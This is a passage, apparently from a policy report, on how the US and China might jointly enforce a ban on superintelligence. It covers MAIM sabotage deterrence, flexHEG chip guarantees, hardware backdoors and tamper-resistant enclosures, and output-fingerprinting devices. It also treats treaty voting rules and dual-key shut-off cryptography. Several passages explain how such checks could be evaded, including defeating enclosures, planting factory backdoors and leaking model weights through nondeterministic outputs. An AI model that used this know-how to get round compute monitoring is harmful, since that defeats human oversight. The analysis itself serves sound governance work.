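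The historian Leopoldo Nuti, a reviewer in the forum, doubts that troublesome allies explain the change. Nuti thinks the superpowers cooperated because each could now destroy the other and they needed to stabilise Europe, where the Soviet Union's main fear was a nuclear-armed West Germany. James Cameron's *What History Can Teach* similarly treats Cold War arms control as partly a way for the superpowers to contain challenges to their joint dominance. On this view, Washington and Beijing would need a strong common interest in the existing order before they policed anyone together. China's leaders are less satisfied with that order than Soviet leaders were with the division of Europe.

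Nuti also points out that both superpowers made exceptions when they had more urgent concerns. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States set aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme because it needed Pakistan. The Soviet Union did not criticise India's nuclear test in 1974, partly because a nuclear India could help balance China. The non-proliferation treaty survived these exceptions, but a ban on superintelligence might not survive similar ones if a single project is enough to cause a catastrophe.

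The comparison with joint enforcement is weakest for the tools. The superpowers worked mainly through aid, arms sales, security guarantees and export rules, which gave neither much new ability to hurt the other. International inspectors went mostly to countries without nuclear weapons. The treaty therefore shows that rivals will cooperate when B is large and D is close to zero, but it offers little evidence of how much added exposure they would accept.

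When one superpower did suggest force, the other declined. In July 1963 John F. Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear sites, and got no encouragement. China was the third party both times, which may make its leaders more wary of a pact between two powers to stop everybody else.

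Julia Macdonald asks in the same forum whether China would be as willing to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union was. Recent experience is not encouraging. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and China abstained, although both had voted for the sanctions. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) finds that fewer countries can get what they need for a bomb when suppliers form a cartel, but expects cooperation to get harder as great-power competition intensifies. Petrovics (2026), however, argues that nuclear cooperation serves the interests of the United States, Russia and China.

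In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe think collusion between two powers would not be enough for AI because too many countries and companies matter. They prefer a wider cartel that includes leading AI companies. They add that AI lacks the choke points of nuclear technology, though this is truer of software than of the chips needed to train frontier models. A wider cartel might reassure the United States and China by giving other members a reason to object to misuse, but every new member would be another possible source of leaks.

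### China and the Proliferation Security Initiative

China has already turned down an invitation to join the Proliferation Security Initiative, an effort to stop other countries' weapons programmes by force. In December 2002 Spanish forces, acting on an American request, stopped a ship sailing from North Korea to Yemen and found Scud missiles under bags of cement. They released the ship and its cargo because international law gave them little basis for seizing the missiles and Washington wanted Yemen's help against terrorists. George W. Bush responded in May 2003 by launching the initiative, a non-binding pledge by eleven countries to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related materials.

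The United States deliberately left China out of the initiative at the start. *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (Belcher, 2011) reports that American officials expected China to delay agreement or cheat. Relations had also suffered from a failed interdiction in 1993, when the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of delay, inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found none.

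Russia had joined the Proliferation Security Initiative by 2005, but China had not. *China Won't Sign On To PSI* (Lanfranco, 2005) reports that Zhang Yan, the Chinese foreign ministry's head of arms control, said that year that China shared the initiative's aims but that its members had not completely ruled out operations beyond international law. This worry had some basis. Belcher writes that John Bolton, the American official in charge, apparently wanted to stop ships on the high seas without permission from the countries where they were registered. American allies and other US officials refused, and the initiative's principles promise to respect international law.

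The legal objection does not seem to be the whole explanation. *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) and Interdiction at Sea* (Su, 2012), by a Chinese legal scholar, found that operations under the initiative had largely been lawful. By 2019, 107 states had endorsed its principles, according to the Arms Control Association. China's foreign ministry still does not mention the initiative in *China's Non-Proliferation Policy and Measures* (2025), its list of the efforts China has joined. In 2004, China also had a reference to interdiction removed from a draft UN resolution, even though the reference could have given such operations a firmer legal basis.

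China had little to gain from joining, because other countries' searches would make proliferation harder with or without Chinese ships. Membership would also have offended North Korea, and Belcher notes that China and Russia feared a de facto blockade of that country. China also imports most of its oil by sea, so it has reason to oppose anything that makes stopping ships seem normal. In January 2026, after the United States seized a Russian-flagged tanker in the Atlantic, China's foreign ministry called the seizure a serious violation of international law (Mo 2026, *China says US seizure of Russian-flagged tanker violates international law*).

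But China accepts some enforcement. Lanfranco notes that in July 2003 it joined an American programme to screen US-bound containers in the ports of Shanghai and Shenzhen. Those inspections took place on Chinese territory, and China could end them.

China might therefore join a partnership that it had helped to design and could restrain. Its refusal is weaker evidence of whether it would later leave such a partnership. In 2003 China could also let others do the work, but it would have nobody else to rely on if it and the United States were the only enforcers.

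### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, think that exposure to a rival's sabotage can make relations safer. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a country with sole control of superintelligence could develop weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence. No great power would trust a rival with that, so each would sabotage the other's project before it succeeded. If both expect this, neither has much to gain from trying for sole control.

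Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival finishes its AI project, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja would aim the threat mainly at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. They propose that rivals discuss what would provoke sabotage, respond in small steps before large ones, avoid fortifying their data centres and gradually introduce verification.

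For joint enforcement, this means some added exposure would be useful. If each country could wreck the other's forbidden training runs, neither would have to rely on the other's promise to stop. Each would then gain less from cheating, so the partners could manage with less intrusive inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a halt without some way to detect and defeat violations.

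Oscar Delaney, writing for IAPS, breaks the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is, taking the United States as the leader. Delaney sees about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If it did, Delaney puts the chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months at 60 per cent, and the chance that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war also at 60 per cent. The chance that all three claims hold is therefore about 25 per cent. These figures are one analyst's judgments, and Fearon argues that nuclear weapons would still protect a country that had fallen behind in AI, which would lower the first estimate.

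Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), objects that rivals cannot see each other's progress well enough. Chips and data centres are easier to monitor than improvements in algorithms, and DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Research is spread over many laboratories, and a breakthrough might come faster than spies could report it. Arnold also worries about false alarms. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and respond with an attack.

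Fear of such mistakes could make both sides attack sooner. In Arnold's account, a government that expects its rival to see it as close to superintelligence also expects an attack, and may strike first. Spying to prevent mistakes could also raise tensions, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can probably steal its research.

Other critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Researchers at RAND pointed out that a government that stops its project gives up about as much as one whose rival sabotages it, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. David Abecassis, who also worked on the draft agreement, argued that AI-run research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too soon for rivals to respond. Delaney added that a country could expand its projects so gradually that no single step seemed to justify a war.

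Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would be dangerous in any race for superintelligence. Governments will spy on each other's laboratories and prepare attacks on them whether or not anyone calls it MAIM, and the proposal is meant to bring some order to this. They say that in most projections, AI-run research would take months or years to reach superintelligence. They also say deterrence doesn't need exact limits. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. Small acts of sabotage would show where the limits are. Even a determined rival would have to spend money and time protecting its project.

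This is a good answer to the complaint that MAIM creates the danger. It gives less reason to think that more powerful sabotage tools would help two countries that can already sabotage each other. Small attacks are also unclear signals, because a government whose cooling system fails has to work out whether the failure was a warning, an accident or the start of something larger.

### When vulnerability would calm the partners

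Joint enforcement could correct some of MAIM's weaknesses. A chip register and resident inspectors would help China show that its new chips were for a cloud service. The draft agreement's training ceiling would give both sides a clearer limit than "intelligence recursion". But clear information would not calm them if it also made a surprise attack more likely to succeed.

Each side would have to know that it could still respond after the other attacked. Otherwise each would be safer striking first, and better tools would make them quicker to do so. Mutual kill switches might meet this requirement, but a shared list of sites would not if one side could destroy every listed site before the other responded.

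For mutual vulnerability to restrain both partners, they would also have to fear losing their data centres about equally. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a state losing the AI race might be happy to lose a less valuable asset if its opponent lost a more valuable one. If China were well behind, it might accept losing its data centres in return for America losing its own. The vulnerability would then restrain only the United States, and American leaders would probably respond by protecting their data centres or attacking first.

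Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if nobody can prove who carried out an attack, because the risk of sabotage discourages a project whoever is responsible. Two partners would need better evidence of who was behind an attack. If a third party, a criminal or a faulty power transformer stopped a Chinese training run and Beijing blamed Washington, both would hedge more. Mueller considers the ability to trace attacks clearly desirable. It is also one of the few tools that would protect one partner without threatening the other.

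Each partner would also have to be confident that nobody would sabotage it if it complied. The United States might find this condition the hardest to meet while its officials describe an American lead as the best protection against Chinese AI. If China expected American sabotage even if it complied, it would have no reason to comply and a strong reason to hide its chips.

Finally, the partnership would depend on neither side expecting to gain too much from cheating. Vaynman and Volpe argue that an AI cartel is possible only if members cannot keep an advantage secret for long and could not use it to eliminate a rival. Two governments that both thought superintelligence was uncontrollable could therefore probably tolerate considerable exposure to each other. But if either hoped to use superintelligence to dominate the other, a few months of successful cheating might seem worth the risk of losing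 every data centre it had declared.

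## Limiting what the tools can reveal or do

Each partner in joint enforcement needs to know whether the other is complying, but inspectors would collect much more information than that, and Article X of the draft agreement would give all of it to both governments. Engineers can sometimes build equipment that reveals only whether a partner is complying. Such equipment would reduce the added exposure no matter who controlled it, so neither partner would have to rely on the other's good intentions.

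### Inspecting a warhead without seeing it

Arms control specialists have worked on this problem for decades. Suppose Russia agreed to dismantle some nuclear warheads, and American inspectors wanted to confirm that a sealed container held a real one. Plutonium gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a detector outside the container could show whether there was plutonium inside and roughly how much of it was plutonium-240, an isotope that makes up very little of weapons-grade plutonium. But the full measurement might also show the exact composition of the plutonium and the materials around it, which would help a weapons designer work out how Russia had built the warhead.

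An information barrier puts the detector and a small computer in a closed box. The computer compares the measurement with thresholds both governments agreed on in advance, turns on a green or red light, and erases the data. In 2009 Russian engineers at the Sarov weapons laboratory demonstrated such a device to American specialists. It checked whether a container held plutonium, whether there was more than two kilograms of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1.

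The host fears that the box will leak secrets, perhaps through a hidden memory chip or tiny variations in the delay before the light comes on. The inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to show green for a dummy warhead when somebody gives a secret signal. Satisfying both sides is hard because officials at a weapons site will want to examine any equipment before it goes near a warhead and will not let it leave afterwards, so the inspectors cannot take home the box that made the measurement.

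Joint design helps with both fears. If engineers from the two countries choose every component together, and neither side accepts a part it does not understand, there are fewer places to hide anything. Britain and Norway began a joint project of this kind in 2007. Researchers at Princeton later built an information barrier around the 6502, the processor in the Apple II home computer. Nobody designing the chip in 1975 could have expected it to be used for inspecting warheads, and its roughly 3,500 transistors are few enough for specialists to check one by one.

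A sound design does not guarantee that each box follows it, so the inspectors also choose boxes at random. Suppose the host supplies ten supposedly identical boxes. The inspectors pick one for the measurement and take the other nine home to take apart. If the host rigged one box, the inspectors have a nine in ten chance of finding it. If the host rigged two or more, the inspectors will take at least one of them home. When the inspectors supply the boxes, the host can protect itself in the same way.

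This works only if the people taking the boxes apart can recognise a fault, and if nobody alters the chosen box before the measurement. Even then, a green light doesn't prove that an object is a warhead, because any lump of weapons-grade plutonium would pass the Sarov tests. Inspectors could compare each object with a genuine warhead, but they would first need a way to confirm that the reference warhead was genuine. No treaty has yet used an information barrier to check real warheads.

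For AI, the box would have to determine, for example, whether a cluster had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train one model. This is much harder than checking plutonium, which emits nearly the same radiation for years. A cluster runs different programs from hour to hour, and its owner can disguise one as another. A box that could tell these programs apart would need far more computing power than a 6502, so it would be harder to check for hidden functions.

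### A processor in place of an inspector

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose attaching such a device, which they call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), to AI chips. They point out that rivals could solve much of the verification problem with a trusted inspector who saw everything and reported only whether each side was complying. The major powers are unlikely to agree on an inspector, so flexHEGs would do the job instead.

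Its main part is a "guarantee processor", which sits between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre and can read what goes in and out of the chip. A tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds the processor and the chip. To show that a model stayed under the training ceiling, the guarantee processors on all the chips involved would count the operations, combine their counts over encrypted links, and sign a statement that the total was below the ceiling. Foreign officials would receive the signed statement without seeing the model, its training data or the exact count. If somebody broke into the enclosure, sensors would trigger the erasure of the secret signing key, and that device could no longer sign statements.

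Cryptographers can in theory prove some of these claims with software alone, but according to IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, such proofs still take far too much computation to be practical for AI.

FlexHEGs could work in two ways, and a nervous partner would care a great deal which one was used. In the first, the device only produces statements, and only when the owner asks for them. A government that refused to request them would arouse suspicion, but its chips would keep running. In this case the enclosure only needs to show whether someone has opened it, so seals and cameras might be enough at first.

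In the second, the device also blocks forbidden work, so the enclosure has to disable the chip before an attacker can get around the rules. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest burning out the chip's circuits with a voltage surge or igniting a reactive material on its surface. Petrie, Aarne and their co-authors would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. The precaution is sensible, but a Chinese owner would still have to be sure that the manufacturer had taken it.

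The simplest way to control changes to the device's rules, according to Aarne and Petrie (2025) in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, is for the device to accept new rules only if every member of a small group of "approvers", probably major states, has signed them. Washington could not then quietly add a rule that slowed down Chinese chips. Each version of the rules would expire after perhaps three months, to stop owners from keeping old ones, and a chip without a current version would lock. This brings back some of the danger of expiring licences, which Aarne and Petrie would reduce by letting a majority of approvers, or even one, extend the existing rules.

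Aarne and Petrie are more worried about a government that secretly finds a way around the device on its own chips. It could then refuse to sign any changes, leaving its rivals bound by rules it could break. They think this might make binding rules unacceptable to important states. They expect an agreement based only on signed statements to be more stable, because a country that caught its rival cheating could respond immediately.

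The version without blocking therefore seems better for relations between the partners, since it gives neither a new way to stop the other's chips. But it would not stop a third party that declined to provide statements, so the partners would need some other tool for that.

### What engineers have built

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one kind of flexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Two years later, nobody appears to have built a complete one.

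Some of the parts already exist. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that monitors a chip in fine detail through its power use. Nvidia sells chips with a confidential computing mode that can provide evidence of what software they are running, but in 2025 the company did not claim that the mode could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. IBM and a smaller company, Private Machines, sell security modules with the highest American rating for tamper resistance. An enclosure for an AI chip is harder to build because it must keep intruders out while letting as much as 1,200 watts of heat escape.

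Petrie and Aarne think that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures now available, though they cannot estimate how much effort each chip would take. If each chip took a week of laboratory work, a state could defeat the enclosures on a few chips but would struggle to do so on 10,000 without anyone noticing.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that if chip designers built the technology into new products, those products would take roughly four to eight years to displace older chips in frontier development. Retrofitting would be faster, and they favour doing it by replacing the network card, which already handles the data that an AI chip exchanges with chips in other servers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that governments could start ordinary inspections now, although these take a lot of staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which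 would include destroying sample hardware to test it and looking for active deception, are not yet feasible.

FlexHEGs could keep a rival from learning what a data centre was computing, but the rival would probably still learn where it was. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) said they would remove the need for chip registries and human inspections. Aarne and Petrie now expect both to be needed at first, because the enclosures will be imperfect. Inspectors would have to visit randomly chosen chips to check for tampering, so they would need to know who owned the chips and ideally where they were.

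### A change made in the factory

A buyer would not easily trust the published design of a guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie recall the suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted a weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, a public American standard for generating random numbers. To make it harder to plant such a weakness, they would have engineers from rival countries justify every design choice to each other. A buyer that accepted the design might still wonder whether the chip it received matched it.

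For the manufacturing stage, they propose cameras and foreign observers in the factory, testing laboratories chosen at random, and detailed examination of about one finished device in every 1,000. If a saboteur has altered n devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

This gives about 10 per cent for 100 altered devices, 63 per cent for 1,000, and almost 100 per cent for 10,000. Sampling therefore protects well against a hidden shut-off function, which would have to be in a large share of China's chips to cripple its AI industry, but poorly against theft, because a single altered device may be enough to steal a model. Aarne and Petrie would also distribute devices to customers at random, so that a saboteur could not send an altered one to a particular laboratory.

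But the examiners can find only the kinds of tampering they know how to detect. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) reports that a survey published in April 2026 found no single technique that gave enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A saboteur can change the chemical treatment of a few transistors without altering the visible wiring, or swap the silicon inside a finished package. A software update can't repair this kind of sabotage.

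Simpler chips are easier to check, and the guarantee processor would be much simpler than the AI chip beside it. It could not be as simple as a 6502, though, because Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to double-check the work of one of the 192 main computing units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip.

Another approach is to have each side supply its own guarantee processor and to release data only when the two processors' outputs match. An American backdoor could not then falsify a statement without causing a mismatch with the Chinese processor's output. However, either processor could shut off the AI chip by producing an output that doesn't match. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors and a majority vote, which would solve this if the US and China could agree on who should make the third.

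The work of making enclosures is easier to divide. Each country could make the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want to build something the other could not open. Aarne and Petrie reject the same arrangement for guarantee processors, because one side could deliberately build in a flaw and use it to restrict the other's chips.

### Devices outside the chip

Because it is hard to trust a chip that someone else made, some researchers would put the checking equipment elsewhere in the data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes devices vetted by both sides that could examine the data passing between chips or compare declared work with power-meter readings. Owners could add these devices to the chips they already have.

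Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the data passing through. The owner keeps the data, and foreign officials receive only the fingerprints, from which they cannot reconstruct it. Later the officials pick some fingerprints at random, and the owner has to send the matching data to a secure facility, where computers rerun the declared work and check that it produces the same results. If the owner had lied about one record in 1,000, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one lie.

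Neither side has to trust a processor made by the other. The part that computes the fingerprints might secretly send the officials something else, so a passive glass splitter copies the light in the cable and lets the owner see exactly what the officials receive. The officials can use another splitter to check that the owner has not changed the fingerprints. This protects against factory sabotage better than examining transistors does, because a hidden circuit is much less useful for spying if the owner can read everything it sends.

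The device would make it hard to get the results of a forbidden training run out unseen, though it would not prevent the run itself. AI systems do not always give exactly the same answer to the same question, and an owner could hide information in the variations. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips at full load could leak about 40 million bits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Engineers could prevent most of this leakage by making the system's answers exactly repeatable. Inspectors would still have to watch the building, since someone could carry the model out on a disk.

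Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team, but as of June 2026 they had not built one. The owner would also want to be sure that the device could not be used to cut off the data centre. A bypass would solve that problem, and the officials would notice if the owner used it because the fingerprints would stop.

Scher and Thiergart propose a cruder limit, on the speed of connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but a very slow link to everything else. The group could answer users' questions, which takes little data, but could not efficiently join a large training run, in which chips constantly exchange large amounts. They think this would require only minor changes to existing technology. It would not reveal secrets to the partner or give it an off switch, although inspectors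 would have to visit to check that nobody had added a faster cable. Developers might eventually get around the limit by training models with much less communication.

### Sensors that everybody shares

A partner may also worry less about a sensor if it knows what the sensor can record and receives the same data as everyone else. The Treaty on Open Skies, which took effect in 2002, applied this idea to aerial photography. Its members could fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory with agreed sensors, including cameras that could show details no smaller than 30 centimetres. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that the host could inspect the aircraft before the flight or insist on supplying its own. Any member could obtain copies of the pictures.

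These rules kept secret equipment off the aircraft, but they could not control what people did with the pictures. When the United States withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that Russia appeared to be using images from the flights to help target infrastructure in America and Europe with precision weapons. Supporters of the treaty replied that Russia's satellites could photograph the same places. Russia left in 2021, after the remaining members declined to guarantee that they would not pass data to the United States.

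The monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is harder to misuse. The treaty lists 321 stations at fixed locations, which detect tremors in the ground and sounds in the sea and air, or sample the air for radioactive particles. The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, and every member can get the raw data and the centre's analysis. Although the treaty has never entered into force, the network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

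Nobody can redirect a seismometer from one country's secrets to another's. A tremor shows where an explosion happened and roughly how large it was, but it reveals little about the bomb's design and nothing about the test site's guards or power lines. But a host can switch off its stations. Several Russian stations stopped sending data in August 2019, after an explosion at a missile test site released radiation. Other members quickly noticed, and the missing data was itself a warning.

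Seismometers can't detect training runs from a distance, as they can nuclear tests. Koopmanschap and Barten warn in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that satellites may miss sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100s. Other sensors would have to be close to the chips, and the best places for fixed stations would be the few factories that package them. Every member could receive a count of the chips leaving these factories without learning anything about an individual data centre.

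Such a count would also add little to what outsiders already know. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI used sales and other records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. But it had traced only 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings. A shared record of how many chips each company owned would therefore expose the partners much less than a shared list of addresses.

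A monitoring system could treat each signal according to how much it gives away.

| Signal | What every member could receive | What should stay behind an information barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Chip shipments | Totals by type of chip and by owner | Delivery addresses |
| Satellite pictures | Pictures of large commercial sites, which each partner can already take | Pictures of small or military sites |
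| Power draw | Whether a site stayed below an agreed level | Continuous readings and measurements of individual power lines |
| Network traffic | Whether the random checks succeeded | The traffic itself and where it went |
| Location of a chip | Whether it is in the declared country | Timings that would narrow down the city |

Power draw is a good signal for checking that chips are off. It is less reliable for telling one kind of work from another, and Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult if a state tries to disguise a training run. Inspectors might then want the continuous readings, and the partners would have to choose between detecting disguised training runs and keeping their power systems private.

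Under Article X, everything the sensors recorded would go to Washington and Beijing, so the sensors would have to record only the agreed answers. Both partners would also have to check the sensors for extra equipment, like the antennas that American technicians hid in UNSCOM's camera system. Choosing duplicates at random would help with this check, as it does in warhead verification.

### What rivals can safely develop together

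Most of these devices need years of further work, and each partner would trust them more if it had helped develop them. Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of technical AI safety research geopolitical rivals could share. They considered four dangers: the research might advance AI capabilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give someone a chance to do deliberate harm.

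Bucknall and colleagues judge that verification research and work on common protocols are easier to share than evaluations or infrastructure. Verification research mostly helps confirm claims that a developer has already made, so it is less likely to make anybody's AI more powerful. Evaluations can require knowledge of cyberweapons or of ways to bring out a model's most dangerous abilities. Infrastructure, such as shared computers and software, has so many uses that a partner could use it for its own purposes. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a collaborator could insert a backdoor into shared infrastructure.

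Their warning also applies to verification. A country that helped design a checking device could leave itself a hidden way to pass the check while cheating. They suggest developing such systems in the open and paying large rewards to people who find flaws. This approach works better for a guarantee processor, whose design needs no secrets, than for a device used inside a military data centre. Once the partners began making and installing the devices, the project would also resemble shared infrastructure more closely, and that offers more opportunities for sabotage than a research programme does.

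Starting with a joint test has a good precedent. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and used their own instruments to measure an explosion at each. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping later arms control agreements. American and Chinese engineers could try to break each other's enclosures on a few old chips, long before either government had to rely on the enclosures.

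### Hacking tools and bombers

These designs would help most with surveillance and chip-based tools, because engineers from both countries can examine the equipment before anyone installs it, and enforcement often needs only a simple answer. If the partners chose flexHEGs that only produced signed statements, they could give up remote shut-off, the chip tool that would expose them most. Barriers on location data would also make an attacker search more, even if inspectors had to know some addresses.

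Secret access to networks is harder to limit. The NSA could not let Chinese engineers inspect its hacking tools, because China could then defend against them. Hackers also need freedom to explore a network, so nobody can write a short list of permitted answers in advance. The partners could require hackers to keep tamper-resistant records of what they did, but the records would cover only operations run through approved equipment, and a government could run others from a different computer.

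Strike forces are slightly easier to limit. Under the New START nuclear treaty, the United States modified its B-1 bombers so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons, and Russian inspectors could check the changes. Similar modifications to other bombers would reduce the risk that Beijing would mistake a conventional raid for a nuclear one, but would not protect a Chinese data centre from conventional bombs. The partners could use short-range weapons based near a particular third party, but the United States would still have its long-range weapons.

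Better barriers to learning where sites are would give them some indirect protection. In the earlier example, a chip register and better weapons together gave an attacker an 81 per cent chance of destroying a small data centre. If barriers cut the attacker's chance of knowing its location from 90 to 40 per cent, the chance of destroying it would fall to 36 per cent. Barriers would not help a large site visible to any satellite. Engineers could also program a missile not to strike targets in China, but American technicians could replace the program, and Washington would be very unlikely to let Chinese engineers put a seal on its missiles to prevent that.

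## Sharing control over when the tools are used

Engineers can limit what a device in a data centre reveals, but they can do little to restrict a bomber or a team of hackers. The partners could still agree on who may use these tools, against whom and for how long. Such rules are easy to write, and the draft agreement contains several. But a government can break a rule about its own weapons whenever it decides the stakes are high enough.

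### Who decides under the draft agreement

The draft agreement makes it harder to inspect a site than to attack one. A challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice, requires consensus in the Executive Council. The United States and China could therefore each block inspections of their own sites or those of a friendly country. Once the Council agrees to an inspection, the host has 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and foreign officials may search anyone who leaves before then.

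Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention has the opposite voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. No member has ever requested such an inspection, so nobody knows how well the rule would work against a great power.

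Article XII lets any member take protective actions, including attacks, without a vote. The target can be any state, including another member, as long as the member taking action has "credible evidence" of a forbidden project. The action has to be necessary, proportionate and, except in emergencies, a last resort. The member must publish a statement of what it is attacking and when it will stop, although it can delay the statement for security reasons. Other members promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation and not to retaliate. India could cite this article to bomb a data centre in Pakistan, or the United States to bomb one in China.

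The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. If it finds that an attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can impose extra monitoring, make the attacker give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions against the attacker. But the Council needs consensus for all "proactive" decisions, a term the draft does not define. If condemning an attack counts as proactive, the United States could veto any finding against itself. If it does not count, the voting rule is unclear, because the draft gives no other. In either case, the draft does not require an accused member to abstain.

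Making the accused abstain would not help while the Council has only two members, because the accuser would then be the only judge. The attacker might also control when the attack ended. An attack must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ceased, but each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, possibly including this certification. China would have promised not to retaliate against a justified American attack, but no joint body could rule an attack unjustified without American consent.

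Scher and colleagues put the right to attack in writing because they think clear threats deter better, and because a written right can come with conditions. They also say that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its safety requires. That is true, but a promise not to retaliate does more than acknowledge it. The partners could keep the conditions and limit the promise to attacks on non-members, or to attacks that both had approved.

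*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the text from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, has a Council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and the treaty's other members would elect ten more. A simple majority could order a challenge inspection. Neither partner could then block an inspection of itself or a client state, but both would have to accept that eight other countries could send inspectors into their military data centres.

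### Two keys for one switch

Dual-key control began with physical keys. Between 1959 and 1963, Britain hosted 60 American-made Thor nuclear missiles. Launching one with a live warhead required both a British officer's key and an American officer's key. This worked because both officers were at the launch site and neither had the other's key.

A chip can apply the same rule with cryptography. The manufacturer stores an American and a Chinese public key in the chip, which accepts a shut-off order only if the order is signed with both matching private keys. Neither government can produce the other's signature, so neither can issue a valid order alone.

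Each order would have to list the identity numbers of the chips it covered and include an expiry date. Otherwise the United States could get China's signature for an attack on a third party's cluster and send the same order to Chinese chips. China would also have to check the list before signing. If some of the numbers belonged to chips at a secret Chinese military site, China could protect them only by refusing to sign, which might reveal the site.

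The partners could also divide a single private key into shares. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key can be the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets a different point on the line. If the line is y = 7 + 3x, the key is 7, and three holders might get the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find the key. One point is not enough, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a kind of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the key. But once two holders combine their shares, whoever does the calculation has the whole key and can use it again alone. For shut-off orders, it is safer for each holder to sign with a separate key.

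### Adding a neutral holder

If both partners must sign a shutdown command, either can protect a client state by refusing. They could instead give a third key to a neutral country, such as Switzerland, and design the chips to accept commands signed with any two of the three keys. If China refused to shut down a friendly government's cluster, the United States and Switzerland could still do it, but no country could shut down a chip on its own.

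Each partner would lose its veto, however. The United States or China could join with Switzerland to shut down the other's data centres. Both partners would therefore have a strong reason to bribe, threaten or hack the Swiss officials who held the key. Switzerland would have no protection from the other two.

If an order needs k signatures from n holders, n − k + 1 refusals are enough to block it. The following table uses two invented figures, a 90 per cent chance that each holder signs a justified order within an hour and a 5 per cent chance that thieves steal each key. The calculation treats the holders as independent of each other.

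| Signatures needed for a shut-off | Who can block it | Chance of a justified order within an hour | Chance that thieves get enough keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two | Nobody alone | 99% | 9.8% |
| Two of two | Either partner | 81% | 0.3% |
| Two of three | Any two holders | 97% | 0.7% |

A two-of-three rule does well on both speed and theft, but the table leaves out the risk that two parties collude against the third. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto because other states could otherwise combine against them, for example by slowing down a type of chip that only one country uses. A government might accept a majority rule if it could not tell whether it would more often be in the majority or the minority. But the United States and China would probably each expect to be in the minority more often, because each would expect the neutral country to lean towards the other.

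### Licences reverse the rule

Expiring licences work even on hidden chips that a shut-off order cannot reach. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building the licence check into thousands of small circuits on each chip, with each circuit controlling some essential function. A valid licence lets each circuit perform a set number of operations, after which the circuit stops working. To get around the check, a thief would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the chip.

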